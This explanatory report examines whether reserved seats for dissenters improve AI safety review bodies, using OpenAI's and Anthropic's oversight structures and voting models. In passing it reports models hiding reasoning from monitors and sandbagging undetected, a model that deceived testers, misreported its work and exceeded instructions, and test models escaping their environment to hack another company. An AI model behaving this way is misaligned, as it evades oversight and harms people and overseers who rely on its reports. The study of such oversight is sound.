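# Do guaranteed seats for dissenters improve the decisions of AI safety review bodies?

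## What is a guaranteed dissenting seat, and what would count as a better decision?

Companies that build advanced AI models submit safety decisions to committees, trusts, advisory groups and outside reviewers. A guaranteed seat is a place on such a body that a rule reserves for a defined kind of member, so the majority cannot exclude them. The rule may require someone who disagrees with the majority, or only someone independent of it. No study has yet measured how such a rule affects an AI safety body's decisions. The existing evidence comes from group experiments, courts, central banks, research review committees and company boards.

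Suppose that five people have to decide whether a company may release a new model, and their evidence is what OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it was also OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking capability that the company calls "Critical", and it was harder to monitor. Developers monitor such models partly by reading the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Astra was less likely than Sol to leave incriminating information there, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected.

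Four of the five members favour release. They argue that the model behaves better than the one already in use, and that the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it. The fifth member objects that if the model has become better at keeping evidence out of its reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because the monitors can detect less. Would the committee make a better decision if a rule had reserved her seat for a dissenter?

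### What a review body can do

A review body is any committee, trust, council or panel that examines an AI developer's safety decisions, whether it advises or decides. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, so it influences any one model mostly through the directors it has chosen. An internal advisory group makes recommendations to the person who decides, who at OpenAI is the chief executive or someone he designates.

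Outside ethics boards usually advise the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies only one with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. An outside reviewer who reads a single report has the narrowest role. Anthropic promised in its safety policy, in the version quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), to seek feedback on a report from experts inside and outside the company. The chief executive and one other officer still decided whether to deploy.

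The same objection needs different support in each of these arrangements. On a five-member committee that can halt a release by simple majority, a lone dissenter needs two more votes. In an advisory group of the same size, she needs to convince only the chief executive, and it may not matter much that her four colleagues disagree. A lone outside reviewer doesn't need a majority because there is no vote.

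Schuett and his co-authors, who work on AI governance, divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. A guaranteed seat is a rule about membership, but the other four choices determine how much the dissenter in that seat can influence decisions.

Schuett and colleagues advise companies to weigh expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception when choosing board members. They expect diverse perspectives to make a board more likely to identify unprecedented risks, which is close to an argument for a dissenter. But the diversity they describe is of gender, race and geography, and doesn't include disagreement with the majority. They also warn that a highly controversial appointee may put off other candidates and damage the board's credibility.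 However, they recommend that nobody be able to remove a member over the substance of his or her decisions, which would protect a dissenter.

The paper sets out more voting options than most charters use. A board can decide by simple majority, by a qualified majority such as 67%, or unanimously, and it can count that majority over all its members or only over those present. Some members may have no vote, and outside experts may get one for a single issue. According to the paper, a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction blocks a release or allows it depends on the default. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to act, and four members favour releasing a model. If the model needs the committee's approval, the fifth member can block it by winning over one of them. If the model goes out unless the committee stops it, she has to win over three.

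### Three kinds of seat, and one role

A view-based seat is a guaranteed seat for someone who holds a stated minority opinion. For example, the charter of the five-member committee might require that one member has argued in public that present monitoring cannot contain the most capable models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's SSC in September 2026, does not hold a view-based seat. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as someone "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", but its announcement does not reserve the seat for someone with his opinion, and his successor could hold the opposite one. It is also unclear whether he is in a minority, since he wrote that he was encouraged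 by how seriously the other members take these issues.

An independence-based seat goes to someone who lacks a specified tie. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes such a seat on committees that decide whether a research finding is too dangerous to publish in full. Each committee would include the lead investigator, a safety reviewer with no affiliation to the study and, in most cases, an outside expert. Anyone who thought the committee was not independent enough could challenge its membership. The rule doesn't require members to hold particular opinions, so the unaffiliated reviewer may agree with the investigator every time.

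A constituency seat is one filled by an outside group, such as employees, minority shareholders or the public. German law, for example, gives the employees of large companies seats on the supervisory board. Such a member answers to someone other than the majority, but when the board is deciding whether a model is safe to release, employees may want the release as much as the executives do.

A devil's advocate is a member assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever he or she believes, and holds no special seat. For example, the chair asks one of the four members who favour release for the best case against it. The assignment guarantees that someone will argue against the option, but it does not supply authentic dissent, which is disagreement by someone who believes the objection.

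A view-based seat comes closest to guaranteeing authentic dissent, but it gives the member a reason not to change her mind. If the evidence persuades her that the majority is right, she no longer holds the view that qualified her for the seat.

### What comes with the seat

Having a seat implies very little about what a member can do. Christiano is a director of the foundation but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. At the other extreme, a member with a veto can stop a release alone, and a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. An intermediate power is to force a second review without dictating its result. Under the scheme in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, for example, a challenge to a publication restriction sends the case to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original decision.

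A dissenter's access to information may matter as much as their vote. An outside board depends largely on what the company chooses to share, and Schuett and colleagues note that a company can withhold material, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. A dissenter who has read only the summary that convinced the other four members has little to add.

A dissenter may also have the right to file a minority report, a written statement of dissent attached to a body's decision. The report may stay inside the company or go to the public. People can have the right to object in writing without holding a seat. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single large project to build human-level AI, uses the "dissent channels" of several US agencies as a model. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, employees can report a potential safety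 failure in a power plant through a formal process. Most of these agencies formally prohibit retaliation, but fear of it has often kept people from using the channels.

### What "better" means

Decision quality is how often a body reaches the choice that the full evidence supports, with each kind of error weighted by its cost. A miss approves something unsafe. A false alarm blocks or delays something safe. Let *p* be the share of models that are unsafe, *m* the chance that the body approves an unsafe one and *f* the chance that it blocks a safe one, and let a miss cost *M* and a false alarm *F*. The expected loss per decision is then

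*p* × *m* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*

and a seat improves decisions if it makes this sum smaller.

Some invented figures show why the weights matter. Suppose 5 models in 100 are unsafe. Adding the fifth member lowers the share of unsafe models the committee approves from 40% to 30%, but raises the share of safe models it blocks from 10% to 20%. Per 100 models, she prevents an average of 0.5 misses and causes 9.5 more false alarms. The committee is wrong far more often with her, but its decisions are still better if one miss does more harm than 19 false alarms. Two people could agree on all these rates and still disagree about the seat, because one expects a miss to cause a catastrophe and the other expects it to cause a bad month for customers.

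Noise is variation in judgments that is unrelated to the merits of the case. For example, a committee might pass a model in a quiet week but fail it on the same evidence in a busy one, or its verdict might depend on which of two equally qualified people holds the seat. Noise can cause both misses and false alarms, and a committee that sees each case only once cannot detect it.

A good outcome does not prove that a committee made a good decision. Suppose that, on the full evidence, a model has a one in fifty chance of causing serious harm, and that this risk is too high. A committee that approves the model makes a bad decision, but 49 times in 50 the harm will not occur and nobody will notice the mistake.

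Blocked releases are harder still to judge, because nobody observes what the model would have done in public use. In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive in testing than the version before it and at times misreported its own work. The decision may well have been right, but nobody can say for certain whether OpenAI avoided a disaster or raised a false alarm. Stanciuc also does not name the person or body that decided, so the article gives no basis for crediting a committee.

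Decisions are even harder to judge by their outcomes when catastrophes are rare. Christiano puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and presents these numbers as subjective beliefs. Suppose a colleague puts the risk for the year at 0.4%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 96% if Christiano is right and 99.6% if the colleague is, so a quiet year is very weak evidence about which of them a committee should have listened to. Counting catastrophes across many committees would take thousands of releases. If a seat halved the chance of catastrophe per release from 1% to 0.5%, a conventional statistical test would need about 4,700 releases with the seat and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 47 of the releases without the seat would have led to catastrophe.

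Researchers therefore study decisions that somebody can check, such as puzzles with a known answer or rulings that a higher court reviews. Their results apply to decisions about releasing a model only to the extent that the tasks resemble those decisions.

### The case for the seat and the case against

The best-known argument for bringing in a dissenter comes from Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist who developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. Janis held that in a close-knit group the wish for harmony can override critical evaluation, so members agree to a plan that several of them privately doubt. One of his eight symptoms of groupthink is the presence of a "mindguard", a member who shields the group from unwelcome information. His remedies included inviting outside experts and assigning a devil's advocate. The management scholars Sally Fuller and Ramon Aldag criticize the theory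 as too deterministic and object that laboratory tests of group decisions leave out the circumstances in which real groups work.

Supporters of a guaranteed seat can accept much of that criticism, because their argument requires only that people hesitate to contradict a majority. They think the fifth member helps even when she loses the vote, because a doubtful colleague finds it easier to speak once somebody else has. She may also know something the others do not. Experimenters study that situation with tasks called hidden profiles, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Supporters argue that a rule is necessary because the majorities that most need a dissenter are the least likely to invite one.

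Opponents expect the seat to produce uninformative objections, delay or token dissent. A member chosen for her opinion may object to safe and unsafe models alike, in which case her objections don help the others tell them apart. Answering her objections also takes time, which needlessly delays the release of a safe model. Or the other four members may discount what she says because they expected it, while the company points to her presence as proof of its caution. They may also look less hard for problems once finding them is her job. Schuett and colleagues have the same worry about ethics boards as a whole, since teams that rely on a board's work might assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

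## How do AI companies fill their safety review bodies today?

OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the chair of its Safety and Security Committee and at least one other director of its foundation will not sit on the company's board. The promise makes these directors independent of that board, but OpenAI could still choose people who agree with its executives about everything. Similarly, the trustees of Anthropic's trust have no financial stake in the company but may hold any opinion of its safety work.

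### How OpenAI's committee lost its chief executive

OpenAI's board created a committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety and security. OpenAI (2024) named nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five were the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine therefore worked for OpenAI, and five of those six worked under Altman, so any of the five who thought a model was unsafe would have had to argue the point in front of their boss.

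The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and recommended, among other things, that it become independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the resulting changes. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in September. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman left, and the list of members no longer included any employees. The committee also gained the power to act with the full board to delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern.

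The change took the employees, who knew the models best, off the committee. Kolter is a computer scientist, but D'Angelo runs the website Quora, Nakasone had led US Cyber Command and Seligman had been general counsel of Sony. OpenAI arranged for its leaders to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and for the committee to meet regularly with the safety teams. A member who doubts a briefing can question those teams, but she has to know what to ask.

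### The terms of October 2025

The committee's independence became a legal matter when OpenAI reorganised. The company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, and at first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, spent about a year reviewing the plans, and OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

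The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Delaware obtained, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains nearly the same ones. The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the foundation. The agreements confirm that the committee can halt a release even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds, and they also let it require lesser safety measures. California's memorandum adds that a contract between the foundation and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

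The power to go beyond the written thresholds matters to a dissenter. In the five-member committee described earlier, the objection was that a model may draw fewer flags because monitors can detect less of what it does. That may be true even if the model satisfies every threshold. If the committee could only check whether the company had followed its own rules, its chair might rule the objection out of order. Under the 2025 terms, the members can halt the release if the objection persuades them.

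The chair must be a director of the foundation but not of the company. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the company's directors regularly see, plus any further information they receive about safety. Independent members often have less information, and these rights reduce that problem, but the memorandum gives them only to the chair.

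On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. In principle, then, a director who sits on both boards should judge a risky model by the same standard as one who sits only on the foundation's. The argument for separate directors is that people may find it hard to set financial interests aside. For example, a director who had approved a revenue plan would have to disregard it when deciding whether to delay a model, even if the delay would ruin the plan. California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, so its attorney general evidently saw a risk of confusion.

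The agreements prevent the majority from abolishing the reserved seats, but it can still fill them with like-minded people. The foundation's board chooses its own members, and until September 2026 all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

The agreements set a condition for only one seat on the committee, the chair's. They also require a second director to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find one, but that director need not join the committee.

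California provides some outside protection. OpenAI must give the state's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and the two sides can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court. If OpenAI left the additional seat empty after the deadline, the state could presumably sue. The memorandum offers no comparable help to a member who loses a vote. It provides for twice-yearly meetings between the attorney general's office and the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, but it does not mention meetings with the Safety and Security Committee or give a dissenting member any right to report to the state. It also does not explain how that committee votes, referring instead to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published two years later.

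### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI filled the additional seat on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although some press reports said he had joined both boards. If he had become a director of the company, he would not have counted towards the two people who must stay off its board.

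Christiano clearly counts under Delaware's terms. California's are less clear, because they require at least one "current" director of the foundation, besides the chair, to serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, one of the directors serving then would have to leave the company's board. If it refers to directors at the deadline, Christiano meets the requirement. The second reading seems more natural, since the purpose was to have another director who answers only to the foundation.

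The foundation went well beyond what either agreement required. It praised Christiano for taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". So it chose him partly for his views, although the seat's rules concern only his ties. His selection is evidence that a majority will sometimes invite a critic without being forced to, but weaker evidence of what majorities usually do, because OpenAI chose him in an unusual summer, after its models had hacked another company.

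Christiano published his reasons for worry along with his risk estimates. He thinks AI may fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, and six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for results, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done when that earns more reward. He believes people would permanently lose control of a superintelligent system built this way.

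A member with these beliefs may care less about any one release than about how fast the company automates its own research. Christiano lists slowing development as one thing companies can do on their own. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so he can raise the matter there. But halting a release is a single decision made at a specific time, while a company speeds up its research through hundreds of smaller decisions, most of which will never reach a board committee.

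Christiano may also have allies at OpenAI. He wrote that many of its researchers and leaders share the concern about very rapid self-improvement, and he endorsed a post on the subject by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If the people he is supposed to challenge accept his premises, they will disagree with him about what to do and how soon, and they could find him easier to listen to than a critic who rejects the whole enterprise. That also makes his presence on the committee weak evidence of how it would treat someone it thought plainly wrong.

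The independence rule excludes only directors of the company, so Christiano counts as independent even though he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that the company still builds on. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models, where he will now recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. A rule that also barred former employees would have excluded one of the few people who know how the company trains its models and have said publicly that its industry is not on a safe course.

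### What the committee has done with its power

The committee's record was secret for its first year as an independent body. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He did say that the October agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

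Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes him as saying there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model, and that the company had not pushed back.

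This testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. Outsiders can't tell whether the delays were wise, because neither Kolter nor OpenAI has published which models were delayed or what the members feared. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays the company was willing to accept. Outsiders also don't know whether the four members agreed from the start or one persuaded the others, and they would need to know that to judge the value of a dissenter.

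The informal delays may be the more useful part of the record, because a single member can ask for data without winning a vote. If the company has to answer before the final review, the request delays that review. OpenAI has not published the procedures that determine whether one member can insist on an answer.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. A year earlier, Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who later signed the coalition's report, told O'Brien he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

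OpenAI could fix this under the existing terms. The company must supply the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. But most members of that board also sit on the company's board, so a committee member who wants two engineers to recheck a safety evaluation may have to persuade colleagues who trust it.

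The coalition had other concerns about the overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the coalition thinks, but it is still an odd way to describe a body that can halt the company's releases.

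The coalition's most serious example concerns a decision that may never have reached the committee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before resuming its hacking tests three days later. About 700 of its AI agents then took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

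These were decisions about development, which the committee oversees, but the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee's members about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation. If the members first heard of the problem in late July, no dissenter among them could have acted on 27 June or 7 July. A committee seat gives a dissenter little influence over decisions that employees make between meetings and don't report to the committee.

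Not For Private Gain called the restructuring a major loss for the public. Much of its criticism rests on what OpenAI has not published, so the committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. The coalition also wrote before Christiano's appointment, which resolved its complaint about the missing director but not its complaint about staff. Christiano knows far more than most directors about how models misbehave, but he too is a part-time member with another job.

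If the other members have not changed since late 2025, the committee now has five members, three of whom sit on the company's board. Under simple majority voting, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need one of those three to vote with them to halt a release.

### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, 19 days after Christiano joined, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Nothing in OpenAI's statements suggests that the two events are connected.

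Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision, saying that the model was deceptive and also went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole. Jain is an employee, not a member of the committee, and OpenAI does not credit the committee with the decision in either report.

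OpenAI's usual procedure suggests that management made the decision. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, says that the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, first recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group may therefore have recommended against release and leadership agreed, with the committee only hearing about it. Or the committee may have asked for a delay, as it had done twice before, and management then decided to drop the model. Executives may also have acted before anyone asked them to.

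In the first and last of these cases, the reserved seats had at most an indirect effect, perhaps by leading executives to expect objections from the committee. A committee member could have changed the outcome by arguing only in the case where the committee asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain had already asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee uses its authority. The cancellation shows that OpenAI will withhold a model on safety grounds, but it can't count as a success for the committee until the company makes that disclosure.

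Jackson (2026) drew a different lesson in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He praised the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. On this view, who sits on OpenAI's committee matters less than the fact that the committee belongs to OpenAI. A supporter of guaranteed seats could reply that governments do not yet make these decisions, so somebody inside the company has to for now.

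A dissenter on the Safety Advisory Group would hear about a problem much earlier than one on the board committee. She would also be more exposed, because every member works for the company and the group only advises. The group's work also has little legal backing. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. The framework overlaps with the older policy, and OpenAI says it will keep using both. But according to Not For Private Gain, the newer document omits the group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. California can penalise OpenAI for violating the newer document, but the company might be able to stop listening to the group without breaking any rule the state can enforce.

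### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from release decisions than OpenAI's committee is. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024. No trustee may have a financial stake in Anthropic, so every seat is an independence-based seat. The company's executives cannot vote out a critical trustee, but the other trustees can decline to re-elect her, so a trustee who is always in the minority needs votes from people she disagrees with to keep her seat.

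The trust's appointees have held a majority on Anthropic's board since April 2026. In principle, this is much stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, which keeps two directors apart from a majority that sits on both boards. Anthropic's four appointees out of seven directors can win a vote, and they were chosen by people who gain nothing from a profitable launch.

But the trust can only act slowly. Suppose one trustee believes a model due out next week is unsafe. She has to convince the other trustees, who have to convince the directors they appointed, who have to instruct the executives. If the directors disagree, the trust can replace them, but the model will probably be in public use before the new directors have read the evidence. At OpenAI, a committee member who convinces enough of her colleagues can stop a release directly.

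Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models, gives the trust a more immediate role, with powers over the outside review of the company's risk reports. This could matter to a dissenter because an outside review provides evidence that doesn't depend entirely on management's account. The trust could also use one of its four board appointments to bring in a known critic of the company's plans. The trustees would decide this themselves, much as OpenAI's foundation decided to appoint Christiano, and later trustees could choose differently.

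The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic bodies. The last column concerns minority reports and other public records of disagreement.

| Body | Who appoints its members | Guaranteed seat and its type | Power | Is dissent published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Independence-based: the chair may not be a director of the company | Can require safety measures or halt a release | No; its proceedings are confidential |
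| OpenAI Foundation board | The board itself | Independence-based: at least two directors, including the committee's chair, may not be directors of the company | Appoints and removes the company's directors | None known |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | None known; members are OpenAI leaders | Recommends safeguards, which the leadership can reject | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Independence-based: no trustee may have a financial stake in the company | Appoints and removes four of seven directors; has powers over outside review of risk reports | None known |

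## How much can one minority member change?

Paul Christiano has one vote on a committee that probably has five members. Under simple majority voting, that vote changes the result only when the other four split two against two. His arguments could matter more often, because each colleague he persuades adds a vote. Their effect depends on whether he has evidence and whether the others can tell a sound objection from a mistaken one.

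### Counting votes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The group has an odd number of members, so it cannot tie, and each member has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half. The members are independent, meaning that one being right makes another no more or less likely to be right. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

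Suppose that five independent members judge whether a model is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If the fifth member is right only 60% of the time, this falls to 81.0%, and if she tosses a coin, to 78.4%. The differences are small because her vote seldom matters. At least three of the other four are right 65.17% of the time, so the committee is right however she votes. They split evenly 26.46% of the time. If she is right with probability *q*, the committee is right with probability

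65.17% + 26.46% × *q*

If her accuracy rises by ten points, the committee's accuracy therefore rises by about 2.6 points. If she votes by coin toss, her seat adds nothing, because the other four could break their ties the same way.

Extra seats can make a group's decisions worse. If three members are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Adding two members who are each right 60% of the time lowers that to 78.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the general trade-off in which adding weaker members lowers the group's average competence but makes it easier to outvote one person's mistake.

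However, the fifth member's accuracy matters only when the others are split. Suppose she is right 60% of the time overall but 90% of the time in those cases, perhaps because they concern monitoring and she is the only one who has studied it. The committee is then right 89.0% of the time, more often than with a fifth member who is right 70% of the time in all cases, so a company that compared the two candidates by their overall records would pick the wrong one.

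If one member of a five-person committee votes against every release, a model goes out only if three of the other four approve it. If those four are right 70% of the time about safe and unsafe models alike, replacing an ordinary fifth member with him cuts the share of unsafe models approved from 16.3% to 8.4%, but raises the share of safe models blocked from 16.3% to 34.8%. If one model in ten is unsafe, the change is worthwhile only when approving an unsafe model does more than 21 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The company could get the same result by abolishing the seat and requiring three votes out of four.

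### When the other four make the same mistake

Real committee members are rarely independent. They read the same reports, learned the same methods and work under the same deadlines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such common causes usually make their errors coincide. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it can't undo the effect of a misleading report they have all read. If the monitors in the GPT-6 Astra example had simply become less able to detect misbehaviour, all four members who favoured release would be wrong for the same reason.

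Suppose the four always make the same errors and so vote together. The committee is then right 70% of the time, as often as any one of them, and the fifth vote never changes the result. If they vote together in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the committee is right 76.8% of the time, and the fifth member's vote decides about 13% of cases, compared with 26% when the four always vote independently. So a dissenter's vote changes the result least often on committees whose members think alike, and these are the committees where supporters of guaranteed seats most want dissenters.

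Two people who read the same report separately may still make independent mistakes in interpreting it, so the theorem could be applied with the shared evidence held fixed. Each member would then have to be right more than half the time even when the report is misleading, which is implausible. If a misleading report leaves each of five members with only a 30% chance of being right, their majority has a 16.3% chance, so the company would do better to ask one of them at random.

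Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a more realistic version of the theorem, in which members are right more often than not but some evidence misleads them. Larger groups still do better on average, but they no longer approach certainty. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case in ten and clearly the right way in the others, a committee's accuracy approaches 90% as it grows but never exceeds it. Only better evidence can raise that limit. A dissenter who has run a different test can supply it, but the other four members have to hear about the test and believe the result before it changes their votes.

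### Persuading the majority

In an example with invented numbers, the majority would approve 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. A selective dissenter objects to 6 of the 10 unsafe models and to 18 of the 90 safe ones, so three quarters of her objections are mistaken. She has no power except to argue, but the others heed half of her sound objections and a tenth of her mistaken ones. She stops 3 unsafe releases and delays an average of 1.8 safe ones.

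If the seat instead goes to a member who objects to everything, the others learn nothing about a particular model from his objections, so they can't tell which ones are sound. If they heed a tenth of them, he stops 1 unsafe release and delays 9 safe ones, which is the result the company could expect from delaying one release in ten at random.

Finally, suppose the selective dissenter can delay a release on her own. She then stops all 6 of the unsafe models she objects to and delays all 18 of the safe ones. The unsafe models count as stopped only if the company uses the delay to find and fix the fault, rather than waiting a month and releasing the same model.

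With *M* and *F* again standing for the costs of a miss and a false alarm, a seat pays if

*M* / *F* > safe releases delayed / unsafe releases stopped

| Arrangement | Unsafe releases stopped | Safe releases delayed | Pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective dissenter who has to persuade | 3 | 1.8 | 0.6 false alarms |
| Member who always objects, heeded a tenth of the time | 1 | 9 | 9 false alarms |
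| Selective dissenter who can delay alone | 6 | 18 | 3 false alarms |

A selective dissenter who can only persuade is worth having even if a miss is somewhat less bad than a false alarm, and almost nobody believes misses are less bad when the release is advanced AI. Giving her the power to delay releases is better than having no seat if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. But compared with persuasion alone, that power stops 3 more unsafe releases and delays 16.2 more safe ones, so the company should grant it only if a miss is more than 5.4 times as bad. If a miss is four times as bad, a seat with the power to delay is better than no seat but worse than a seat without that power.

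The 0.6 comes from three ratios. There are nine safe models for every unsafe one, so a member who objects at random improves decisions only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. The dissenter is three times as likely to object to an unsafe model as to a safe one, which lowers that threshold to 3. Her colleagues are five times as likely to heed a sound objection as a mistaken one, which lowers it to 0.6. In this example, her colleagues' judgment lowers the threshold more than her own does.

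The assumption that most needs checking is therefore the one about her colleagues' judgment. If they heeded three in ten of her objections, whether sound or mistaken, the ratio would go back up to 3. If sound objections were harder to follow than mistaken ones, and her colleagues heeded a tenth of the sound ones and half of the mistaken ones, she would stop 0.6 unsafe releases and delay 9 safe ones. The ratio would then be 15, worse than for the member who always objects. This could happen when a real flaw shows up only in a technical argument about monitoring, while a false alarm comes with a frightening transcript. Experiments can measure how often groups recognise a correct minority.

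The ratios also rise when unsafe models are rarer. If only 1 in 100 of the approved models were unsafe, the dissenter who has to persuade would do more good than harm once a miss was more than 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The figure would be 33 if she could delay a model on her own, and 99 for the member who always objects.

The example also assumes that the other members work as hard as before. Suppose they relax, as opponents of the seat fear, and approve 15 unsafe models instead of 10. She stops 30% of them, or 4.5, so 10.5 are released. Without her, 10 would be released, and the public would be slightly safer.

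### Why a dissenter might look harder

We have so far taken the dissenter's objections as given. In practice she has to find the evidence for them, which takes time and may annoy people. Economists have studied what would motivate her to do it.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might want people to argue for opposite sides instead of asking one impartial person to investigate both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives a simplified version of the reasoning. A decision maker can move in either of two directions or keep the status quo. Evidence may or may not exist for each move. She should make a move if investigators find evidence for that move alone, and keep the status quo if they find evidence for both or neither. Investigating takes effort, and she can't check how hard anyone worked or write a contract that pays for evidence,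 so she can pay investigators only according to the decision she makes.

For example, suppose a company has given a model to a small group of testers and could either withdraw it or release it to everyone. An investigator can look for evidence of danger and for evidence that the model is ready, and each search has a 50% chance of success. He gets a bonus if the decision moves away from the status quo. One search gives him a 50% chance of the bonus. Two searches also give him 50%, because a quarter of the time he finds nothing and a quarter of the time he finds both kinds of evidence, which cancel out. He therefore has no reason to do the second search. Paying him when the status quo is kept would not help, since he could earn that money without searching.

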